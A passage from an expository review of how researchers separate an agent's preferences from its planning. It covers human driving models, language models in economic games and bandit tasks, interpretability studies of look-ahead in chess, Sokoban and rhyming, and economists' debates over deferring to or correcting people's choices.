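Kim and colleagues let the depth of planning vary from one situation to the next. They used records of 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, with five possible actions at each moment. Their program contains four planners that share one reward. Each planner adds up rewards over its own number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. The number of steps is 2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians and 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the drivers. A separate component weights the planners according to the situation.

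The main test was how often the program's most probable action matched what the person did, in road layouts and traffic scenarios new to the program. The top and fourth rows compare it with a standard program, which plans without a cut-off.

| Program | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no cut-off | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planner with a fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four planners, weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
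| Four planners, weights vary by situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

For the pedestrians, most of the improvement over the standard program came from putting any limit on planning depth, while for the drivers most of it came from combining several depths. The third and fourth programs have the same number of adjustable parameters, so letting the weights vary by situation accounts for a gain of 3 percentage points for the pedestrians and about 4 for the drivers.

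The learned reward changed much less than the fit. Kim and colleagues compared each person's reward from the standard program with the one from their own program, and the average correlation was about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Rewards also vary when the same program is trained twice, with correlations between runs of 0.80 to 0.85 for the pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for the drivers. So switching programs changed the drivers' rewards no more than retraining did, and the pedestrians' rewards only slightly more.

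The order of training explains part of this. The program first learned the reward with all four planners weighted equally, then fitted the weights for each situation. Letting foresight vary therefore improved the predictions but could not change the learned reward. When Kim and colleagues trained the reward and the weights together, the resulting program imitated people less well.

The reward and the planner sometimes favour different actions, which suggests that they play different roles. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrians' situations into ten types, by position on the road and distance to the nearest car. The learned reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten. The program as a whole stood still more often than it stepped forward in four of them, and people did so in six. One would expect this if people want to get across and the planner accounts for the danger,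 but it doesn't establish that people's own preferences divide up that way.

Nobody has independently measured how far ahead these people looked, so Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with personality questionnaires. People with higher anxiety scores had less variable planning depths (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for task performance. More impulsive drivers showed a larger shift in depth near another car (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment), but that shift was barely reproducible when Kim and colleagues retrained the program. They suggest testing the measure properly by putting people under time pressure and checking whether the inferred depth falls.

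The program in the bottom row of the table, which imitates people's actions directly with no reward and no planner, predicted both groups best. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision tied with it at 0.794. Neither estimates what the drivers want, which is a problem for anyone who treats accuracy as the goal.

### Language models in three games

Abels and colleagues applied joint estimation to three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games with a scripted partner whose rule was in the prompt. The games lasted one to five rounds, and in each round both players chose a number from 0 to 10.

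In the *public goods game*, each of two players has ten tokens and decides how many to contribute. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose much of what they kept if their joint contributions are below a threshold. In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, they draw on a shared stock that regrows but can collapse. Choices in all three games also affect the environment, and the prompt lists those effects separately from the money.

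Their Preference-Behavior Model gives an outcome the value

θₘ · [(1 − θₐ) · X + θₐ · Y] − θₑ · |X − Y| + θₙ · E,

where X is the language model's own money, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental result. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θₙ cover money, inequality and the environment. Altruism, θₐ, runs from 0 for an agent that counts only its own money to 1 for one that counts only the partner's.

Five further settings describe how these values become choices: the discount factor γ, the probability ω of looking only one step ahead, the precision of the choices, a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and the probability ε of a random lapse. With n actions available, the probability of action a is

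(1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε/n.

Here p_full comes from softmax choice over the discounted value of the whole remaining game, and p_one comes from softmax choice over the current round alone.

A two-round public goods game shows how preferences and planning could be estimated separately. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, and the partner copies the other player's previous move. In the last round, an agent that contributes a token loses 0.4 and its partner gains 0.9, so only an agent with an altruism weight θₐ above about 0.31 would contribute. In the first round, a contribution also brings back 0.9 a step later, so a purely selfish agent would contribute only if its discount factor is above 0.44. Altruism can therefore be estimated from the last round and foresight from the first. Real choices are noisier, and the weights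 for inequality and the environment complicate the estimates.

When the choices fit more than one explanation, the prior influences the conclusion. Abels and colleagues gave every level of altruism the same prior probability, but chose priors for the planning settings that favour patient, full-length planning. Ambiguous choices therefore tend to count as evidence of selfishness rather than short-sightedness. They regard this as a safeguard against inventing unnecessary biases, which is reasonable, but it is also a normative assumption.

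The language models also took 15 one-off choice tests, most of them adapted from experiments with people, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient. Without instructions about what to value, all three models made choices in these tests that suggested about equal concern for both sides' money, with θₐ near one half. In every game, θₐ was close to zero, and the estimated weight on the environment was also much lower than in the tests.

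Short-sightedness can't explain this gap on its own. Abels and colleagues used the preferences fitted to the one-off tests to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. All three language models still earned more for themselves than those preferences predicted. The tests and the games seem to bring out different behaviour even when foresight can't affect the choice, and it's not clear which, if either, reveals a lasting preference.

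No reported comparison removes only the two planning settings, discounting and one-step planning. The closest one replaces the whole model of imperfect choice with a perfect planner that almost never deviates from its best action, and fits only the preferences. This version predicted choices in new scenarios worse than the full model on every reported measure. But much of the loss could come from removing the noise, because a planner that almost never errs assigns a tiny probability to any action other than its best one. The result therefore supports modelling imperfect choice in general, but doesn't show how much the two planning settings contribute.

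To check their estimates, Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas describing what a language model should value, 23 of which specify definite priorities. The fitted preferences correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off tests. The method recovered extreme preferences well, but a model told to give money a weight of 1/3 and one told to give it 1/2 had almost the same average estimate in the games, 0.47 and 0.48 respectively.

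One persona cared only about the environment, so its environmental weight should have been 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The language models may have put less weight on the environment in the common-pool game. The game may also be a poor test, because holding back often protects both the resource and the player's own earnings, so different motives lead to the same choice. The persona is an instruction, not a known preference, so a mismatch could mean that the language model ignored it or that the method estimated the model's preferences wrongly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

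### When prediction is evidence of preferences

In most of these studies, the main evidence is that the fitted model predicts choices it hasn't seen. This is weak evidence about preferences if the new choices come from the same kind of situation as the old ones. At the first door, every pair of γ and v with the same product predicts the agent's next hundred choices equally well. In 2016, Evans and colleagues gave the plainer example of a smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may correctly predict that the smoker will have another cigarette tomorrow while misidentifying what the smoker values.

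An observer learns more from testing predictions in a new situation when rival explanations predict different behaviour there. For example, an agent that takes the later item 73 per cent of the time when both are at one door is very unlikely to be the agent with different tastes in the table above. Abels and colleagues ran such a test by fitting their model in one game and using it unchanged in another. The model usually predicted the exact choice at least as well as an optimal planner with the persona's intended priorities, so it captured something that carries over between games. But they transferred the preferences and the planning settings together, so errors in the two could still cancel, as the minus signs do in the reversed decomposition.

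Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied fitted preferences to a different kind of behaviour. They used a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, in which a language model repeatedly chooses between two outcomes and the researchers fit a numerical utility to each. The outcomes included saving people of various nationalities or religions, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. Across seven language models, the utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

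Each language model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition in which, according to the prompt, a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes if the entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which prize each had been written for.

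The language models didn't write detectably better for a prize they preferred. Over 8,400 comparisons, the text written for the preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. The improvement wasn't statistically reliable in any of the 28 combinations of language model and task. A larger gap in utility between the prizes didn't raise the win rate, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated prize.

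When a direct appeal to try hard was added, the language models wrote better texts in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the panel preferred these texts in 77 per cent of comparisons. Some prizes also affected how well the models wrote. When winning would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no stated prize.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives, and that an apparently misaligned ranking is therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their evidence well, at least for the seven language models they tested, which did not include the strongest available. The second needs more care, because a language model that can't be motivated by a prize might still act on its ranking when it chooses between outcomes directly, as happened in 94 per cent of the held-out cases.

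More than one combination of planner and reward could also explain the result. The utilities may describe only how the language model answers questions about pairs of outcomes. Or the model may value the outcomes but fail to connect the quality of its writing with a later prize, just as a greedy agent takes the 2 whatever is behind the second door. The weaker texts for harmful prizes count somewhat against this second explanation, because they suggest that a later consequence can affect the writing. But a model trained to avoid harmful requests could react to the harmful wording without looking ahead.

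## Do an agent's internals or its own reports settle the question?

Examining an agent's internals can show whether its decision procedure looks ahead, even when its behaviour fits several explanations. Inspection alone can't show which internal quantities count as the agent's reward, because somebody has to label them. The agent's own reports might provide those labels, but language models' reports often don't match their decisions.

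### Behaviour, algorithm and labels

In the 2020 post *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers the agent's policy, which is what it does in every situation. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes labels showing which parts of the algorithm are the agent's beliefs, which are its preferences and which select its actions. Full access at one level gives full knowledge of that level, so the difficulty is getting from one level to the next.

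Many algorithms produce the same policy. For example, the greedy agent's choices at the two doors could come from a greedy program or from the planner that looks ahead but dislikes the step between the doors. Anyone reading the code can tell the two programs apart, because only the planner looks up the second door before choosing at the first. An observer without the code has to guess, and Armstrong thinks favouring simple algorithms works well for this.

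The same algorithm can also be labelled in several ways. Suppose the program multiplies 3 by 0.5, compares the result with 2 and takes the 2. The 0.5 could be a discount factor, which would make the agent impatient. It could also be the agent's estimate of the chance that the second door will open, or an allowance for the agent's blurred view of what is behind that door. The code is the same in each case. But a helper who knows that the door always opens should wait on the agent's behalf if the 0.5 is a mistaken estimate of that chance, and take the 2 if it reflects impatience.

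Simplicity doesn't help us choose the labels. Armstrong points out that it tends to favour labelling the whole agent as the action selector, because that labelling doesn't have to specify where the other parts begin. (This is the indifferent planner from the degenerate decompositions.) He proposes adding assumptions about beliefs and preferences, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. An observer who accepts that assumption could let the agent watch the second door open twenty times in a row. If the 0.5 climbs towards 1, it behaves like a belief. If it doesn't change, it may be impatience or a belief that doesn't respond to evidence.

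A commenter on the post objected that preferences might not be in the code. A robot's program could have parameters a, b, c and d, and its "preferences" could be some function of them that only onlookers compute. Armstrong replied that the function would then also be a labelled model, in the onlookers' heads. He agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, just as people use them to interpret each other, and added that even the programmer's labels might not be the most useful ones. This reply saves the method, but if the labels belong to the interpreter, inspecting the agent's internals can't reveal the right ones in the way that it reveals the algorithm.

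Another commenter thought the labels would come more easily, because a hockey game is simpler to describe if you separate what a team wants from how it plays. Then only one part of the description changes when the teams switch ends. The reply was that people find this split easy because they already have a theory of other minds, and that a learner without one might not. Whether such a learner would find it easy is an empirical question, and so is what researchers will find inside a trained network.

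### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers have made much more progress on the narrower question of whether a network's choice depends on moves it hasn't yet made than on what the network wants. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that takes in a board and outputs a probability for each legal move. They ran it without the engine's search program, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not.

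Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. Then they copied the internal values, or activations, for a single square from the altered run into the original one and measured how far the correct move's probability fell. The unexpectedly important square was the one where the player's own next move would land, two turns after the move being chosen. Patching it in the tenth of the fifteen layers cut the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the current move's destination and the altered square, which matter for obvious reasons, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle gave an average cut of only 0.55.

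Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads activations, to predict the square where that later move would land. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

So on these puzzles the network isn't greedy, and an observer can rule out a one-step horizon without varying a later payoff. The result concerns a single line of play in positions chosen because they seemed to need calculation. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines.

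Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They fed the activations from each layer into the network's final step, which shows the move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but was later overtaken. Most of these puzzles (87.3 per cent) involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of them the network plays a quiet move instead.

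Someone who saw only the moves could attribute this to poor foresight or to a preference for safe positions. The activations are evidence against poor foresight, because patching the later move's square still had an outsized effect and a probe could still decode the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations in a late layer towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

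Sandmann and colleagues call the caution a failure of the network rather than a preference, and give two reasons. First, the network has a second output that estimates the chances of winning, and in 97.0 per cent of the lost puzzles this output rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move played. Second, the search procedure that generates the network's training targets would have put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move.

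Both reasons depend on the assumption that the network values winning. The caution in the late layers helps determine the network's move, but the estimate of winning chances does not. An observer who looks for preferences in the parts that determine the choice would therefore call the caution a preference. In chess, "failure" is surely the better word because everybody knows the point of the game, but nobody has agreed rules for what a person is trying to achieve when they turn down a risky job with better pay.

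### Plans in Sokoban and in verse

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found something closer to a whole plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of how its moves change the board. For every square, they trained probes to predict whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps first, which gave it more time to compute.

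To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way round. They altered the activations so that the squares on the short way read as "never" and the start of the long way read as the next step. The agent then solved the level by the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random alterations of similar size. The same method made it push a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random alterations.

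Anyone watching that agent from outside would conclude that it likes walking. The experimenters know that they changed something inside it, which they call the plan. But a probe learns "never" from what the agent later does, and an agent that strongly disliked a square would also never step there. "Plan" is a much more natural interpretation because the routes are connected and improve with extra time, but the vector alone doesn't show which label is right.

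For language models, most of the evidence comes from rhyme. In 2025 researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, since superseded, completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted a planned word of their choice in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

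Later studies disagree about how common this is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activations of three families of open models, more clearly in larger ones, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on those activations. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering shifted planning across 23 open models, both in rhymes and in question answering, where a model planning to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. The difference in methods may explain part of the disagreement. Patching replaces information the model already has, while steering adds a signal that can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports results in between. In the Qwen-3 family, planning for a word such as "accountant" improves with size, and models often settle on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom plan far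 ahead in a couplet.

An intervention can also locate a decision inside a model without showing that the model looked ahead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used 100 pairs of minimal puzzle boards with different best moves to test a language model trained on such puzzles by reinforcement learning. Copying late-layer activations from one board to the other switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. It made that move in 10 pairs without any copying, and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying activations in three middle layers changed nothing. These results show where the model turns the board into a move, but not whether it calculated or memorised that move, because either kind of answer would carry over in the same way.

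### Which number is the reward?

Suppose an inspector patches the agent's internals at the first door and finds that its choice depends on what is behind the second. This rules out the greedy reading, but the agent could still be impatient, have different tastes or dislike the step, because all three kinds of agent take the second door into account. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to find what value the agent's procedure gives the later item, and then whether the procedure lowers that value through a discount or a dislike of the step.

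Finding no look-ahead in an agent's internals doesn't settle what it wants either. A program that stores 2 for taking and 2.7 for waiting, and picks the higher, doesn't consult the second door when it chooses. But the 2.7 could be either a reward for waiting or a forecast saved from an earlier calculation. If it is a forecast, the agent wants the later item and places no value on waiting itself.

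Researchers have searched language models for something like a reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model started writing it. The probe needed less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer. They call these "value neurons", by analogy with the brain. When they switched off the top 1 per cent in one layer at a time of a model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of neurons at random left accuracy between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent. In the one layer where they compared tasks, recall of facts barely changed.

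Those neurons clearly matter for solving problems. Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations anyway. Better controls also wouldn't change the fact that the researchers decided to count a correct answer as the reward. That choice is reasonable for a model trained to get answers right, but a probe for success finds what predicts success whether or not the system is pursuing it, just as a bored exam candidate can tell which questions are going well.

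*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from a model's choices instead and works back into the architecture. Its experiments force the model to answer an economic question with a single token, so the answer is a softmax choice in which the model's raw scores for the permitted tokens take the place of utilities. Six indices measure how well the choices conform to the axioms of utility theory and to restrictions on how the odds may vary. Because the model's internals can be inspected, the study also identifies particular components of the mechanism that turns a menu of options into a choice, which economists can't easily do with people.

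An observer could estimate the differences between the scores from the outside by asking the question many times and counting the answers, so reading the scores directly gives the same black-box knowledge, only faster and more exactly. The scores also measure the whole appeal of an option, so they can't separate the discount factor from the value of the later item any better than choices at the first door could. Locating components could tell the observer more. If one component responded only to the item and another only to the delay, the observer would have something much closer to Armstrong's labelled diagram.

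### Knowing the better action and not taking it

Another way to get labels is to ask the agent. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a row of buttons and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Each button pays a random amount around an unknown average. Pressing an untried button may pay badly but gives information that is useful later. A greedy player keeps pressing the button that has paid best so far.

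The Gemma 2 models tested did roughly that. With ten buttons, the largest model tried 6.5 of them on average and did most of its exploring in the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, it tried 45 per cent of them.

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out a standard solution, compute its recommendation and act on it. The solution scores each button by its average payment so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has seldom pressed. The model's working picked out the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases it went on to press that button 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for this figure.)

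This rules out the explanation that the model acted greedily because it couldn't work out what the far-sighted rule recommends. It also makes failure the more plausible reading, because the prompt told the model to maximise its total and the model had just computed how. But an agent can compute what a rule recommends without preferring to follow it, just as a student can solve a textbook problem about saving and then spend all of their next pay. An observer can call the presses mistakes only by assuming that the instruction became the model's goal.

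When Schmied and colleagues had every button tried once at the start, the largest model came close to the standard solution's performance. They conclude that models choose well once they have enough information but explore poorly. The result isn't decisive, because a model that disliked untried buttons would also improve once there were none left to avoid. A better test would leave some buttons untried and tell the model their average rewards. A model that had only failed to value information should then press the best of them, while one that disliked unfamiliar buttons might still hold back. Gemma 2 is also an old and fairly small model family, so the percentages may not carry over to current models.

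### Stated costs and revealed costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared what models report about their objectives with what their decisions imply. The models read descriptions of patients and had to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. In separate conversations, they gave the probability that the patient was ill. If that probability is p, the expected costs of the three decisions are

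(1 − p) · (cost of a false alarm), p · (cost of a missed illness), and (cost of deferring).

Yamin and colleagues assumed softmax choice over these costs and estimated the ratios between them from each model's decisions. They also prompted each model to state its own ratios. The stated and estimated ratios can imply different behaviour. Suppose the probability of illness is p = 0.2, a false alarm costs 1 and a deferral costs 0.5. If a model's stated cost for a missed illness is 10, it should defer, because ruling the illness out has an expected cost of 2. If its decisions imply a cost of only 2, it should rule the illness out, at an expected cost of 0.4.

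The table gives the share of each model's decisions that match the best choice under each set of costs.

| Language model | Costs it reports in general | Costs it reports for a specific case | Costs estimated from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

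The last column has an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose its costs to fit the decisions, but the reports still fit the decisions poorly for three of the four models. An observer would have to either reject the general reports as accounts of the models' true objectives or treat between 42 and 76 per cent of the models' decisions as errors.

There is also evidence against treating the estimated costs as fixed preferences. When Yamin and colleagues added a model's own earlier probability to the prompt, the model deferred less and the estimated cost of deferring rose. The share of decisions that fitted the estimated costs also rose, to between 85 and 100 per cent. The prompt contained no new evidence about the patient, and it is hard to see why repeating a model's own number to it would change its preferences. More likely, the models hadn't been making full use of their estimates before,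 and some of what looked like a preference for deferring was a fault in how they decided.

The same problem appeared when Yamin and colleagues supplied accurate probabilities. If beliefs and costs were separate parts of the model, one could predict the benefit of these probabilities by changing the beliefs and holding the costs fixed. Those predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual benefits (−0.26). When the costs were allowed to change as well, the correlation was 0.75. Yamin and colleagues say their method describes behaviour, not the mechanism behind it, so it can't show what changed inside the model.

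### When a report comes from the same place as the choice

Some agents' reports match how they choose. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose on behalf of invented characters, each with randomly generated weights on five attributes of an option such as a flat or a refrigerator. The training examples contained only choices. When asked in a new conversation how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without the training, the correlation was almost zero, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense.

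*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes, as the original study also acknowledged, that training may have taught the model a fact about its preferences, separate from whatever produces its choices. The model would then be recalling that fact, as a person might remember being told they are impatient, without observing anything about the decision. If later training changed the choices, the stored fact could become outdated.

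Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested for that gap by combining reports with inspection. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on choices for 100 such characters and saved it at two stages. At the earlier stage, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By the later stage, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Two smaller models also chose well, but their reports of their own weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices, so trusting those reports would have misled an observer.

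Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 small add-ons on top of each stage, each for one new character, and estimated how much every part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, choosing relied most on layer 49 and reporting on layer 38, so the reports may have come from a different part of the model than the preferences.

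This is the best evidence so far that a report can share a cause with the choice it describes, and the test doesn't require anyone to understand the report. But every accurate reporter was built on the later stage and every inaccurate one on the earlier stage, so some of the difference in similarity could come from the longer training rather than from accuracy itself.

The characters' choices also end in one step, so none depends on foresight. A model that had learned to wait at the first door because of a stored value of 2.7 could pass the same test. Its report of that value would be accurate and would come from the same internal source as its choice, but the observer still wouldn't know whether the value reflected a preference for waiting or an expectation of something good behind the second door.

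## Which preferences should a value learner serve?

A helper that knows exactly how an agent decides still has to choose what to help it get. If the agent at the two doors is greedy, the helper can serve the preferences its choices reveal and take the 2, or it can serve the values the agent would act on if it looked ahead, which might mean waiting. Economists face the same choice whenever people's decisions change with circumstances that shouldn't matter to them. The most defensible policy is to correct an agent that has missed a fact and defer to one that weighs the facts differently. This policy doesn't resolve every case, because some agents have no settled way of weighing the facts.

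### Deferring to choice

At the first door, every effective reward favours taking the 2. A helper that serves effective preferences therefore doesn't need to know whether the agent is impatient, has unusual tastes or dislikes the step.

The economist Douglas Bernheim set out the case for deferring to people's choices in 2016. People's lives are their own, and nobody else has direct access to their experience. Deference also replaces the question of whether someone is better off with a salad or a sandwich, which is a matter of opinion, with the factual question of which they would choose. Thoma (2020) credits the approach with humility about other people's interests. A helper that overrides a choice needs some other standard, and may use its own. Economists often judge people whose preferences shift over time by their long-run plans. Bernheim wonders whether this standard comes from successful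 workaholics who think everybody else should be like them. He points out that one could equally say that happiness lies in living in the moment and that people over-intellectualise when they plan.

Choices aren't entirely neutral evidence, because somebody has to say what the options were. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers it as holding bananas. It actually holds pears, and she prefers the apples in the red box to pears. Bernheim defers to her ranking of the fruit, but to her choice of box only if she knows what the boxes hold. When both items are behind one door, the greedy agent's choice resembles a choice between fruits, but its choice at the first door resembles a choice between boxes, because waiting matters mainly for where it leads.

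### Correcting mistakes

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2007 and 2008 that an observer could infer a person's mistakes along with their preferences, and then serve the preferences. Their method starts from bets. The observer assumes that people prefer more money to less and a better chance of winning to a worse one. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and someone prefers a bet that pays $10 on tails to one that pays $12 on heads. Anyone who thought heads and tails equally likely would choose the $12 bet, whatever their attitude to risk. The choice therefore reveals a false belief, and the observer can work out what the person would have chosen if they had known the true odds.

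This position is strong when the error is about a fact. A helper that copied the bets would lose its owner money by acting on a belief the owner would drop on learning the truth. The greedy agent's neglect of the second door is a similar case. Correcting it leaves the helper with item values of 2 and 3, which the agent's choices at a shared door support.

The method needs a trustworthy account of how the person decides, and Bernheim shows that even a model that predicts choices perfectly may not provide one. Suppose people always pick the option with the highest score s among those whose score u passes a threshold. This rule can be read in two ways, which predict the same choices but call for different help. If u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, people are satisficing, and a helper should look for options with a higher u. If u measures how noticeable an option is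 and s how good it is, people choose the best of the options they notice, and a helper should look for options with a higher s.

### Keeping only the choices that no frame reverses

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to diagnose mistakes as little as possible. In their 2007 and 2009 framework, a choice situation has a set of objects and *ancillary conditions*, such as the time of day or the layout of a menu, that may affect the choice but that the helper treats as irrelevant to welfare. In Bernheim's later statement of the rule, one object is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the ancillary conditions can reverse the choice, the helper draws no conclusion.

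The hyperbolic agent from earlier, with weights of 1/(1 + t), waits at the first door only if the later item is worth more than 4. Five steps earlier, it would have planned to wait for anything worth more than about 2.33. If the moment of decision is an ancillary condition and these are the only two moments, waiting is unambiguously better above 4 and taking the item worth 2 is unambiguously better below 2.33. Between those values, the rule doesn't rank the two options. Outside that range, the helper can rank them without deciding whether the earlier or the later self is the real one.

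The rule can leave many options unranked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had first received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. If one person gave both answers, the rule would show only that the mug is worth between those two amounts to them. The problem is worse for softmax agents, because they choose every option some of the time, so the rule, read strictly, never ranks any of their options.

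Bernheim and Rangel suggested narrowing the gaps by discarding choices made when a person couldn't attend to or process the relevant information, which again requires some diagnosis of mistakes. Somebody also has to decide which conditions are ancillary. If the later item's location is ancillary, the greedy agent contradicts itself by taking the early item at the first door and the later one at a shared door, so the rule ranks neither item above the other. If location is part of what the agent is choosing, there is no contradiction and the helper should take the 2. If the helper discards the first-door choices as inattentive, the remaining ones show that the later item is better when both are available at once, but not whether it is worth waiting for.

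### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues use the term *preference purification* for the attempt to remove mistakes from people's choices. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's complete and consistent preferences. Nobody has explained what mental process would give this inner agent such preferences.

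Their main example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do him. These facts may still not determine a single correct ranking of the two. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, just as Joe does. Removing all of Joe's limitations would then reveal no hidden preference that a helper could serve.

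Infante and colleagues also object to inferring that people make an error because a formula containing that error fits their choices. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. This pair of choices violates standard expected utility theory. One method of purification fits a model in which people distort probabilities, then removes the distortion. But the problem states the probabilities, and anyone who has just read "1 per cent" would repeat it correctly if asked, so the model's fit doesn't show that people misjudged the odds.

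Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer made a related criticism in a 2010 paper on whether behavioural economics is neoclassical economics in disguise. They argue that many behavioural models add psychological terms to a utility function but still assume that people maximise it. The extra terms improve the fit, but the models rely on Friedman's "as if" defence, with little evidence that anyone performs the calculation. The reward R′ has this weakness because it explains greedy choices by a dislike of the step, and the agent's procedure contains no such dislike.

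These criticisms don't show that every correction is arbitrary. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake. The greedy agent is a mixed case. If it is a program, its code may contain the 2 and the 3, so a helper that serves those values isn't inventing them. But a helper that plans for this agent at γ = 0.9 adds a discount factor that the greedy procedure lacks. Infante and colleagues allow something similar, which they call *regularisation*. A professional tidies up a client's inconsistent data to make a decision, without claiming to have found the client's true preferences.

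### Preferences as the best interpretation

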